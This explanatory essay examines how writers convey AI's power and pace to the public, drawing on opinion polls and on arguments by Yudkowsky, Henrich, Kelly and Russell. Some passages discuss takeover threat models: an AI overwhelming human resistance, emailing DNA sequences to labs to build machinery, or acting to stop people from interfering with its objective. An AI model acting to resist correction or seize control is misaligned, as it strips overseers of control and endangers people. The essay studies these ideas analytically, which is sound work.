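# Explaining to the Public Why Intelligence Matters and How Fast AI Is Improving

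## What do writers want the public to grasp, and what do people already think?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work that people do by thinking, such as answering questions, writing programs and planning delivery routes. For about sixty years, mathematicians, novelists, philosophers and bloggers have tried to get people outside the field to take the prospect of more advanced AI seriously. Their explanations vary widely in tone, but most depend on two claims. The power claim is that intelligence gives whoever has it great practical control over the world. The speed claim is that AI systems are rapidly becoming more capable.

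Intelligence here means the ability to predict what will happen and to choose actions that achieve a goal, across many kinds of problem. Book learning is only part of it, and it doesn't require consciousness. A capability is something an AI system can do when asked, whether or not many people use it. Robotaxis, for example, have better safety records than human drivers, but regulation, missing infrastructure and public distrust have kept them to a few cities (Morris, 2026, *VET*). A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, a "model" being the program underneath a product such as a chatbot. Framing means presenting a subject so that some of its features stand out more than others. A journalist who calls a chatbot a colleague rather than a tool nudges readers to ask what it wants rather than who is using it.

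### Four claims that come apart

People who meet the power claim or the speed claim often take it to mean that AI is dangerous or that it will soon change daily life. These are four separate claims, and a person can believe any one without the others. For example, four people at the same hospital could each accept a different one. The surgeon accepts only the power claim. She thinks a machine that really out-thought people could do almost anything, but that today's systems are barely improving, nobody would let such a machine do harm, and the wards will run as they do now for decades. The radiologist accepts only the speed claim. He has watched the software get better every few months, but he thinks intelligence counts for little next to money, staff and legal authority, so he expects neither disaster nor much change. The pharmacist thinks the software is weak and not improving, but expects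 it to poison someone before the hospital stops using it. The administrator thinks it is weak, not improving and harmless, but has bought a licence for every desk and expects the whole staff to be filling in forms with it by spring.

None of the four is confused, though the claims do depend on one another in arguments. The usual case for danger takes power and speed as premises, and also assumes either that the builders will fail to control what the system aims at or that people will misuse it. The case for rapid change in daily life needs a premise about diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and households, which can lag far behind capability.

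Morris, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, sorts public statements about AI in a similar way, along three dimensions: valence (how good or bad the speaker thinks AI is), effectiveness (how well it works) and trajectory (how fast things are moving). Morris splits trajectory into technical progress, adoption and impact. The speed claim is about technical progress alone, the claim about daily life is about adoption and impact, and the danger claim falls under valence. The power claim has no dimension of its own. The closest is effectiveness, which concerns how well AI systems perform rather than how much control a high level of intelligence would bring.

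The scheme is most useful for showing what the seemingly opposite narratives Morris labels "Hype" and "Doom" have in common. Speakers in both agree that AI is highly effective and improving fast, but they disagree about whether that is good news. So a writer can convey how powerful AI is and how fast it is improving, and still leave the reader free to join either camp, or neither.

The claim that AI is improving quickly describes an overall trend. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), particular abilities can appear suddenly even while general performance improves steadily. For example, models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Experts expect further gains across many specialised fields by 2028–2030 but disagree about their size and timing.

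### Who wrote for whom

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* for other computing researchers. Good argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than any human at intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion", and writers have reused his argument ever since. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, took the idea to a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993 and to the general readers of the *Whole Earth Review*, predicting that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years.

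Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 online essay *The Power of Intelligence* argued to lay readers that intelligence is a source of power. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, wrote *Superintelligence* (2014) in an academic style, but it sold well outside academia. Bostrom uses the title word for a system far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. The book's best-known thought experiment, as Morris recounts it, is a machine that uses up the planet's resources to make paperclips. In 2015 Tim Urban, who illustrates his blog *Wait But Why* with stick figures, turned much of Bostrom's material into two long posts for readers with no background in the subject.

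Then in November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which changed the job of explaining AI to the public. Anyone could now try a system for themselves, and many people formed their view of AI from what it did for them on the day they tried it.

The public had already done this by the time the texts of 2025 and 2026 appeared. These texts include *AI 2027*, a scenario from a small forecasting group; *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares for general readers; and an essay by the entrepreneur Matt Shumer for friends and family outside the technology industry. Company heads also write for the public. Morris classifies *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, as Hype and the Yudkowsky and Soares book as Doom. In 2026 Pope Leo XIV devoted an encyclical, a formal papal letter, to AI.

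Over those sixty years, the audience widened and the evidence changed. Good and Vinge had no capable machine to point to, so they reasoned about what a very intelligent one would do, and any claims they made about speed concerned hardware or a feedback loop that had not started. Writers since 2022 can point to how well existing AI systems perform.

### What Americans say about the pace

Far more Americans think AI is developing too quickly than too slowly. In an AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, 64% said "too quickly" and 8% "too slowly" (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The Associated Press's story on the poll, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, gives 27% for "about right". Majorities in both parties said "too quickly", though Democrats (76%) were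 more likely to say so than Republicans (54%).

Other pollsters got similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 63% held that view, 19% said the pace was right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% said they were not sure. YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May and 65% about three weeks later, when it asked a slightly different question.

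Respondents who say "too fast" mean that AI seems to be moving faster than they would like, so these numbers don't show that two-thirds of Americans accept the speed claim. Someone who wants no progress at all would say "too fast" even if they thought progress was slow, while someone who thinks progress is very rapid and is content with it would say "about right". The Associated Press reporters found a person of roughly this second kind, Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old in Albuquerque, who said that AI "progresses fast on its own" and that the speed didn't really bother her.

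Answers to related questions also suggest that people who say "too quickly" are expressing disapproval more than estimating speed. In the YouGov poll where 65% said AI was advancing too quickly, 43% rated its thinking and reasoning as worse than a human's, 21% as about the same and only 17% as better. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 6 in 10 registered voters also said "too quickly" when asked about the *use* of AI, which concerns its spread rather than its capability. If people were estimating how fast capability is growing, their answers should have differed more when the question was about use.

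This disapproval dates back to at least 2023. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* covered a YouGov survey of 1,001 Americans from that summer, conducted for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. In it, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development down and 8% wanted to speed it up. The surveys' wording differs too much to show a trend. Very few Americans wanted to halt AI completely in September 2026, however, and most thought the country had to develop it faster than China, as CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported.

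In March 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 adults whether AI was developing faster than they had expected. Fifty-one percent said it was, 38% said about as fast and 8% said not as fast. Age made little difference, with Gen Z and baby boomers both at 54%, but women were more likely than men to say it was faster (56% to 45%). The answers depend on what each person had expected, and someone who had expected nothing is easy to surprise. Still, so few people said AI was developing more slowly than they had expected that a writer who says AI is improving fast is mostly not arguing with people disappointed by its progress. The poll doesn't show whether the surprised half have any idea how large the change is.

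### What people expect AI to do

Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, asked for dates, which is a better test of belief. Of the 4,046 randomly selected Swedish adults they invited, 1,026 took part between June and October 2024. Respondents said whether AI would lead to each of six developments, and those who said yes chose a time frame, from less than one year to more than 20. A large majority (82.6%) expected medical breakthroughs, typically within six to ten years. Only 28.4% expected machines that could do every type of job as well as humans, typically more than 20 years from now.

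More respondents (33.9%) expected superintelligent machines beyond human control than expected machines that could match humans at all jobs, though superintelligence would seem to require most of the abilities those jobs need. Respondents may have thought of plumbing and nursing when they read "all types of jobs", and of films when they read "superintelligent". Either way, the figures are a poor guide to what Swedes think about any precise technical milestone, and the fieldwork is now two years old.

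The same survey does show that people who expect AI to achieve a great deal disagree about its danger. Fors Connolly and colleagues grouped respondents by their pattern of answers. In the largest group, 47% of the sample, 96% expected medical advances and 11% expected uncontrollable superintelligence. In the next largest, 42% of the sample, 81% expected medical advances and 65% expected uncontrollable superintelligence. The remaining 11% of the sample expected little of either.

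There is less evidence on whether people believe that intelligence confers power. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 65.9% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that AI in science and technology would let humanity push beyond its current limits. YouGov showed people unattributed remarks by public figures, and 65% agreed with one from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI will open up ways of doing things nobody can yet imagine. Both questions present AI as a tool that people use, so someone could agree and still doubt that intelligence itself confers control. YouGov also tested Yudkowsky's statement that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, and 22% agreed while 50% disagreed. Because that statement combines claims about power, danger and near-certainty, we can't tell which of them the 50% were rejecting.

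When people discuss AI in their own terms, they talk more about feelings and jobs than about capability. In a spring survey by YouGov (2026), Americans given a list of words for their reaction to advances in AI most often chose "cautious" (54%), "concerned" (47%) and "skeptical" (38%). Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, talked to the Associated Press about *The Terminator* and about self-driving trucks running day and night on the interstate.

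Specialists also struggle to keep up with the pace of new information. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) identified this as among the main difficulties in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, for which they analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They also found three recurring debates about how developers make AI, whether it is more like a tool or a mind, and how people ought to use it. They place the dispute over slowing down or speeding up AI in the third debate, under morality, and the poll answers seem to belong there too.

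### Worry that ranks low

AI has low salience, meaning that people rank it low among the issues they think important. Eighty percent of Quinnipiac's respondents were very or somewhat concerned about AI. But in Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% of voters named it as the biggest issue facing the country, and 4% put it first or second, compared with 46% for the cost of living.

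The pattern was weaker in that November's midterm elections. About 6 in 10 voters said AI would do more to hurt society, but only about a quarter called it a "crucial" factor, according to Boston 25 News' *Inflation, tariffs and a voter revolt* (2026). The top issues in PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) were the economy and the state of democracy. A quarter is far more than 4%, but much of the difference probably comes from the form of the question, since a voter can call five issues crucial but name only two as the biggest. When a question asks voters to rank issues, concern about AI can grow for years without changing its place, as long as grocery prices keep rising.

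In a poll of 3,008 registered voters reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who did both. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, so they were hardly more likely than voters overall (6%) to rank AI as a top issue.

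One reading is that the belief is shallow, since ticking a box on a survey commits people to nothing. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives, and other polls fit this fairly well. In Quinnipiac's poll, 70% thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed people were concerned about their own. In YouGov's, 19% expected AI to affect their lives a great deal. Politics may also play a part, because worried voters have no obvious way to vote on the issue. In Labow's report, 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI.

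These readings lead to different forecasts. If the belief is shallow, it may fade. If it is sincere but remote, it could quickly become a priority. Jain offers abortion as the precedent. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing the poll with Jain, worried that the equivalent event for AI would be a crisis.

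## Why do writers say that intelligence is powerful, and does the argument hold?

Pollsters have asked little about whether intelligence brings power, but writers have argued at length that it does. Most of them reason that humans control the planet because they are intelligent, so a machine with enough intelligence could control it too. The best-known popular version of this argument is Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Power of Intelligence*, on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he co-founded.

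### From a grey lump to the Moon

Yudkowsky starts by pointing out that the brain doesn't look dangerous. It is three pounds of wet, greyish tissue, wrinkled like crumpled toilet paper, and anyone who came across one in the street would mostly want to avoid stepping in it. Aristotle thought it was there to cool the blood.

The scene then moves back five million years, to predators with teeth and claws and prey with shells, horns, venom and camouflage. Whenever one species evolved a weapon, another evolved a way to counter it. No species was winning, and an observer would have had no reason to think an ultimate weapon was possible.

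Yudkowsky then introduces early humans as the "Squishy Things", which have no armour, claws or venom. He writes as a sceptic explaining why they will never amount to much. The sceptic says that they would need steel to cut stone, and their bodies don't excrete steel. Their fingers are far too big to get hold of DNA. They might cross continents by air one day, but only after another ten million years of evolution. This reasoning makes sense if an animal can do only what its body equips it to do. Humans went on to do all of these things, and walked on the Moon as well. Yudkowsky then asks the reader to explain again why an AI couldn't do anything interesting over the internet unless a programmer built it a robot body.

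The rest of the essay is about the word "intelligence". Yudkowsky complains that people hear it and think of "booksmarts". They picture a chess grandmaster who can't get a date or a professor who couldn't survive outside a university. They say that success takes more than intelligence, "as if charisma resided in the kidneys, rather than the brain". They also say intelligence is no match for a gun and ask where an AI would get money, though intelligent people invented both guns and money. His own standard example of intelligence is an ordinary human being.

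He also says the idea is hard to believe because, although people can imagine going to the Moon or curing smallpox, a single ability that does both sounds like a salesman's promise. His list of promises that sound wrong together includes a trip to Mars, cures for cancer and ageing, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which AI helped to produce in November 2026. He answers that "one trick" has already cured smallpox, built aeroplanes and tamed fire.

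Without the jokes, the argument has four premises:

1. Humans dominate the other animals.
2. Their bodies don't explain this.
3. A general mental ability does explain it.
4. A machine could have that ability, perhaps to a greater degree than humans do.

If all four are true, a machine could gain great practical control over the world, possibly including control over people.

It is hard to dispute that humans dominate other animals in a modest sense. They haven't got rid of mosquitoes, but when people and other large animals want the same land, people usually get it. However, this is a single case. Yudkowsky (2013) concedes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that all the most impressive gains from thinking come from one species. The pattern is hard to find among other animals. Elephants are far more intelligent than moths but have never dominated them, a counterargument included in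 the research group AI Impacts' wiki entry *Second species argument for AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster). So the evidence suits a threshold, above which intelligence starts to bring enormous power, better than a steady increase in power with intelligence.

The premise that machines could outperform the human brain has held up well. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asks what evidence could show that no arrangement of atoms does so (Russell, 2022, in *If We Succeed*). Sceptics sometimes reply that humans might already be near the limit of intelligence. Yudkowsky thinks this unlikely, because most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads and because the birth canal restricts the size of human heads. Intelligence may well have a limit, but it would be an odd coincidence if that limit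 were just above the human level.

### Gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees

Many writers make the argument in a few sentences about apes. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell called his version the gorilla problem. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally started the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now survive only where humans let them. The problem is whether humans could keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. AI Impacts quotes an even shorter version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who says chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans.

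In *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, Katja Grace and Nathan Young (2024) contrast an orangutan that uses a stick to control some juice with humans who use tools, structures and coordinated behaviour to control the orangutan. They then ask, "Should orangutans have felt safe inventing humans, if they had had the choice?"

People who write for lay readers disagree about whether this works. Critics find "control juice" odd jargon and think readers will get stuck on the idea of an orangutan inventing anything. They would rather ask whether orangutans have gained from the existence of humans, or ask the same about chimpanzees, which are more familiar and more closely related to us. Defenders of the original reply that people are inventing AI, so only the question about inventing matches their situation. Others reject both questions, arguing that how apes evolved into humans has almost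 no bearing on how companies train AI systems.

The plainer question is probably better for someone with only twenty seconds, since anybody who has heard of deforestation can answer it. But it changes the subject slightly, because whether orangutans have gained from humans depends on what humans chose to do with their power. A reader who answers "no" has accepted a claim about danger as well as one about power. The Squishy Things make the point about power without leading the reader to feel sorry for an ape.

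There is a little evidence on how people respond to such arguments. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Grace describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in all, each of whom read and rated one of eleven arguments. The ape argument was middling at raising people's estimates of the risk of extinction or loss of control, behind arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand. Every argument averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5 for how compelling it was, including a control "argument" that AI might contribute a lot to music production, which came third. Grace calls the polls small and scrappy, and they didn't compare different wordings of the ape argument. They do suggest that people may call an argument compelling without having followed it.

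### Running, throwing and hands

Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay have objected that human bodies aren't so feeble. A gorilla could tear a person apart, but a person can throw a stone harder and more accurately. People also sweat, which lets them chase an animal through the heat until it collapses. Perhaps early humans were already formidable athletes, and their big brains came later, fueled by meat.

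Joseph Henrich, an evolutionary biologist at Harvard, thinks the order was different. In *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (2023), he says that people first learned to carry water and follow tracks, and that evolving the springy arches and neck ligaments of a long-distance runner became useful only after that. Without those skills, a hunter who lost sight of an antelope would have ended up thirsty and far from home. Henrich also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution* (2025), that men in hunter-gatherer societies reach their physical peak in their early twenties, but the best hunters are between 36 and 40. Eighteen-year-olds don't catch enough to feed themselves, so even in work as athletic as hunting, knowledge matters more than running speed.

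Hands are harder to dismiss. A dolphin with a human mind could not light a fire or smelt iron, so hands were probably necessary. But they weren't enough, because chimpanzees and gorillas have them too. The second premise should be that bodies don't explain the *difference* between humans and other apes, and that claim holds.

A computer program has no hands either, but unlike the dolphin, it can pay or persuade people to act for it. This is a fair answer to the question about the robot body. However, whereas early humans didn't need the antelope to cooperate, the program's power would depend, at least at first, on people who could refuse, get suspicious or call the police.

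### One brain or a million years of practice

Henrich's main objection is more serious, because he denies that individual brainpower explains human success. His favourite evidence is stories of lost explorers. In 1854 Lieutenant Isaac Strain led a party of 27 into the rainforest of Darien, Panama, to scout a route for a canal. They were experienced frontiersmen with ample supplies, and they ignored the advice of the local Cuna people. When their fishhook broke, they couldn't make a good replacement. They poisoned themselves with plants and a deadly toad, and most of the survivors lived on palm nuts, whose acid eroded their teeth. Six men died before a British survey team, using Cuna guides and canoes, rescued the other 21.

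Strain's men had the same kind of brain as the Cuna, and bigger brains than the howler monkeys doing well in the trees above them. But the men lacked inherited know-how. Such know-how comes from what Henrich calls cumulative cultural evolution, in which each generation learns a body of knowledge from the last, alters it a little, sometimes by mistake, and passes on the versions that work. Often nobody knows why they work. Traditional cooks in the Americas add wood ash to maize, which releases niacin and prevents the disease pellagra, but when researchers asked why, people said it was just their custom.

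The same is true of bigger inventions. In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) call the belief in exceptional individual minds the "myth of the heroic brain", and point out that several people independently arrived at calculus, the telephone and natural selection once the ideas behind them were in circulation. Brain size doesn't track success very well either. Neanderthals had larger brains than the humans who replaced them, and human brains have shrunk over the last 10,000 years, the period in which humans gained most of their power.

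This seriously weakens the phrase "one trick". No individual Squishy Thing could have gone to the Moon. *How Culture Makes Us Smarter* says that no individual could design even a kayak from scratch. A single very intelligent machine with nothing to learn from might do about as well as Strain.

Yudkowsky takes up this objection in his 2013 paper, and his first reply is that culture needs the right kind of brain. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from one brain to another, they would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. Some research on animals points the same way. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes the primatologist Christophe Boesch's case that wild chimpanzees built up their techniques for cracking nuts and extracting honey in stages, although researchers have had to infer that history rather than watch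 it. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* reports that bees can learn from one another what none of them could work out alone, an ability that scientists had credited only to humans. If bees have this ability, then it doesn't bring much power by itself, and it also matters how much a brain can learn and what it can do with that knowledge.

Henrich would accept much of this. He argues that ancestral brains grew so quickly because there was more and more worth learning, and that they grew for learning from others rather than for solving problems alone. So he and Yudkowsky agree that humans needed unusual brains but disagree about what those brains were mainly for.

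A second reply is that if, as Henrich argues, what matters is how many minds share knowledge and how well they share it, AI systems could be extremely good at it. Patel put this to Henrich in the interview. Raising and educating a person takes about two decades, while a trained AI can be copied a thousand times, with each copy starting with everything the original knew. Copies could also exchange information much faster than people can talk. And any of them could begin with most of what humans have written down, which is far more than the Cuna could have taught Strain.

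Henrich agreed that AI could greatly expand what he calls the collective brain, but he had doubts. Many inventions began as copying errors or chance meetings, and wars, pandemics and bad weather keep forcing societies to try something new. A population of identical, perfectly informed minds might get stuck on one approach. Henrich and Muthukrishna give cars as a human example. In 1900 more than a third of the cars made in the United States were electric, but in 1908 Ford brought out the Model T, which beat them on price and range, and the industry focused on petrol engines for a century. Henrich suggested to Patel that running many different variants of an AI could fix the problem, so it looks more like a design difficulty than a barrier.

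The remaining objection is that the huge gap between chimpanzees and humans may have come from a one-time gain, when humans went from passing on almost no knowledge to passing on some. Yudkowsky gives an example. Suppose a thousand creatures who pass on 1% of what they learn can outdo a hundred million who pass on nothing. It doesn't follow that a thousand who pass on everything could outdo a hundred million who pass on 1%. Against this, he points to the printing press. People could already write by then, so it only made sharing knowledge more efficient, yet the gains that followed seem to have been larger than those from writing itself. He doesn't claim that this settles the matter, and one historical case in each direction is too little evidence to settle it.

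The third premise therefore needs rewording. Humans dominate because their brains can learn an enormous amount from other people, and because other people had a great deal to teach them. The argument for machine power still holds after this change, but a powerful AI is better pictured as a workforce whose members all know what any one of them knows than as a lone genius locked in a computer.

### Clever people who run nothing

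Readers may doubt that intelligence is powerful because the cleverest people usually aren't in charge. Most readers know somebody brilliant who has neither money nor influence, and they have seen less clever candidates win elections.

John von Neumann is a good test of the argument because he is Yudkowsky's standard example of the upper end of human intelligence. He reputedly frightened the other geniuses of his day. He contributed to mathematics, physics, computing and the atomic bomb, but his highest office was a seat on the five-member US Atomic Energy Commission. He had far less power than presidents who could not have understood his papers.

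Yudkowsky responds in the essay by broadening the definition of intelligence. He argues that charm and political cunning also happen in the brain, so von Neumann's superiors may have been more intelligent than he was in the ways that help people gain high office. This is reasonable up to a point, but not everything that happens in a brain is intelligence, and the claim that intelligence is powerful becomes less informative as the definition broadens. Russell counts a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives, and he defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. These definitions are so similar that intelligence brings power almost automatically.

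How far good choices can make up for a bad starting position is still an open question. A prisoner who always picks the best available action stays in prison if none of those actions opens the door. The claim that intelligence is powerful is interesting only if the world has many opportunities that people haven't noticed and that a clever enough agent could use. Human history is decent evidence that there were many in the past. Five million years ago, for example, nobody looking at a lump of ore would have seen that it could be made into a knife.

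The better reply to the von Neumann problem is that humans are all very similar. Formula One cars all have engines of the same size, so engine size can't explain which car wins, but it does help explain why a moped couldn't compete. Similarly, differences in intelligence between people could be too small to outweigh inherited wealth, connections and luck, while the difference between people and chimpanzees is large enough to outweigh any other factor. Comparisons among people can't show whether a machine beyond the human range would have a slight advantage over us or a far larger one.

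Groups complicate the argument further, because power over other people mostly belongs to organisations, which can do many things that no single member could. In a counterargument to another item on their list, Grace and Young acknowledge that a similar case for alarm would seem to apply to corporations, and that someone should explain why corporations haven't taken over. Presumably this is partly because corporations consist of people, who quit, leak and disagree, and because rival corporations and governments hold them in check. An AI system might have fewer internal disagreements, but it would still have rivals.

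### Squirrels and centre fielders

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, thinks the whole discussion wrongly treats intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness, of which a gorilla has some, a human more and a machine perhaps more still. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog The Technium, he notes that a squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do, and that a calculator excels at arithmetic. Nobody has found a way to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a horse by intelligence, and Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He adds that after two hundred years of industry, machines as a class can beat any human physically, but no single machine beats an average human at everything.

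Russell agrees with much of this. He thinks a single scale of intelligence is useless for AI, because a search engine has an excellent memory but can't plan, and a chess program has the opposite strengths. He says there will be no single moment when AI overtakes human intelligence. Yet he also posed the gorilla problem, and he sees no conflict because the problem doesn't depend on a single scale.

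*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, uses baseball to show that some people can be clearly better than others at something that takes several separate skills. Playing centre field takes running, throwing and hitting, among other skills. Every centre fielder in the major leagues is far better at it than the post's author, because each of them is better at every one of those skills. A reader of the post replied that everyone knows what skills centre field requires, but there is no agreed list for intelligence.

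The argument that intelligence brings power may not require superiority in every mental ability. Squirrels are better than humans at remembering where acorns are, but this gives them no power over us. An agent needs to be ahead in the abilities that bring control, and planning, persuading and inventing are plausible candidates. AI Impacts is right that this part of the argument is vague, since a calculator is better than everyone at arithmetic but has no power over anyone. Kelly's objection therefore works against careless versions of the argument, such as those that draw conclusions about world domination from a chatbot's IQ. It leaves the argument from human dominance roughly as strong as before, though people who make that argument need to say which abilities count.

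Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, start from Kelly's view and draw a more useful lesson from it. They expect AI systems to combine superhuman ability in some areas with blunders that few people would make, sometimes within the same area. A silly mistake therefore doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, though readers who have watched a chatbot fail at something easy tend to forget this. Companies announcing test results tend to forget that an excellent score on one kind of test doesn't show that a system has general intelligence.

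### Thinking is not enough

Another of Kelly's objections limits the power claim the most. He rejects "thinkism", his name for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. Nobody will discover how cells age by reading every existing paper and thinking hard, he argues, because the papers don't contain the answer. Someone has to run experiments, and the cell processes they study take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still learn nothing new about certain particles without a collider. Simulations help less than one might hope, because they run faster than reality only by leaving something out, and someone then has to check against reality whether the omission mattered.

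The story of the Squishy Things leaves all this out. Yudkowsky lists what early humans didn't have, including bronze, iron, hammers, anvils and mines, and a few paragraphs later they have left footprints on the Moon, with no account of the work of digging the mines. The story is good evidence of how much intelligence can eventually achieve, but poor evidence of how quickly, except in comparison with evolution, which is so slow that almost anything is faster.

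The first of two decent replies is that much power is available without any new science. Russell imagines raising everyone on Earth to a respectable standard of living for a developed country, which he estimates would multiply world output almost tenfold, from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. The last tenfold rise in output per person took 190 years and required railways, electricity, computers and much else. He argues that this one would need only AI systems that could apply existing technology more effectively and on a larger scale. Even then, he expects land and perhaps raw materials to become relatively more expensive, and he warns that politics could obstruct this growth.

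The second reply is that a better thinker needs fewer experiments and can pay others to run some of them. In 2013 Yudkowsky sketched a scenario in which an AI works out how to predict the shapes of proteins, emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which promised results within 72 hours, and uses the resulting molecules to build increasingly advanced machinery. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction step in 2020. It saved biologists a great deal of laboratory work, which supports Yudkowsky's argument. But it also gives Kelly some support, because AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades determining, and no molecular factories followed. AlphaFold is a specialised tool that makes no plans of its own, so it doesn't test the whole scenario, but it does show that solving a step that once looked decisive can leave most of the work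 still to do.

Kelly expects AI to speed up discovery significantly and denies only that the results would be instant. Yudkowsky says his paper has to address whether, and by how much, tools for sensing and handling matter would hold back a fast thinker. The disagreement is mostly about how long it would take before anyone could use a machine's idea. The delay may be many years for drugs, because human bodies take time to respond, but it could be minutes for software or for persuading someone over the phone.

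### Giant cheesecakes

Even if the argument is sound and a machine could gain great control over the world, it doesn't follow that the machine would use that control in any particular way.

Yudkowsky himself made this point in a 2006 paper, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, in a passage that the discussion site LessWrong preserves as *Giant Cheesecake Fallacy*. In his example, someone reasons that greater intelligence lets you bake bigger cheesecakes, so a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, and the future will therefore be full of giant cheesecakes. The mistake is to assume that a system will do something because it could, without asking whether it would want to.

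The gap is obvious in the cheesecake example but easier to miss when the prediction is frightening. Yudkowsky's first serious example, in LessWrong's older wiki entry, is that a sufficiently powerful AI could overwhelm human resistance and wipe out humanity. The unstated step is that the AI would decide to do so. His second example in the paper is the hopeful argument that we should build a powerful AI because it could develop medicines that save millions of lives. This argument omits the same step, and company executives are as likely to make this mistake as anyone.

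The people who turned *The Power of Intelligence* into an animated video seem to have noticed the gap. They had already made a video of another Yudkowsky story, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, about the idea that a powerful AI needn't share human values. One of them, who posted the new video to the Effective Altruism Forum under the pseudonym Writer, explains there that the two together are cause for concern. On its own, the video about power gives viewers no grounds for either hope or fear.

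Filling the gap requires a separate argument about goals. Russell argues that people can't specify what they want completely and correctly, so a highly competent machine with a fixed objective will sooner or later pursue something they didn't mean, and may try to stop anyone from interfering. He compares this to the stories in which a genie grants three wishes and the third is always to undo the first two. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky states that whether an AI's great power would be good or bad depends strictly on its goals. The Squishy Things offer little guidance on that, since they used the same ability to cure smallpox and to build the nuclear bomb.

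## How can a mind more capable than a human one be described?

Readers will want to know what dealing with a superintelligence would be like, whatever its goals. Nobody has met one, so writers have to compare it with something familiar. Some put it on a higher rung of a ladder that already has animals and people on it. Others liken it to an opponent who always wins, or to an enormous number of very fast workers. These comparisons lead readers to expect different things. They also differ widely in how well they account for the uneven abilities of today's AI systems, which can help to prove famous theorems and still miscount coffee mugs.

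### The village idiot and Einstein

One of the best-known drawings in the subject is a horizontal line that Yudkowsky describes in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, hosted on Read the Sequences. He starts with the scale of intelligence as it looks in everyday life, with the village idiot at the left end and Einstein at the right. Then he draws a longer line, on which the mouse, the chimp, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end and the line continues to the right past Einstein. Bostrom used a version of this drawing in *Superintelligence*.

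Yudkowsky puts the two humans close together because they have nearly the same brain. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Einstein's genes may have added a few "engine tweaks". He says a chimp couldn't tell the two men apart.

The drawing illustrates that a machine as clever as a dull person may not be far from matching a bright one, though people commonly assume it is. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gives an example in *Situational Awareness* (2024). GPT-3.5 got a D on the economist Bryan Caplan's midterm exam, and in January 2023 Caplan bet that no AI would get an A on his midterms by 2029. GPT-4 got one about two months later. The gap between a D and an A is most of a professor's grading scale, but it was also the gap between GPT-3.5 and the next model.

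It is less clear what the line measures. When Yudkowsky showed it at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to culture, since he had read science fiction about planet-sized brains from the age of twelve, though he admits that fiction isn't evidence.

A simpler explanation is that the two men had different axes in mind. If the axis measures how much two brains differ in design, Yudkowsky is right. If it measures achievement in physics, Hofstadter has a good case, because the mouse, the chimp, the village idiot and almost everyone else would score zero, with Einstein far to the right. If it measures how well someone learns a first language or guesses what a neighbour is thinking, Einstein and the village idiot are side by side again.

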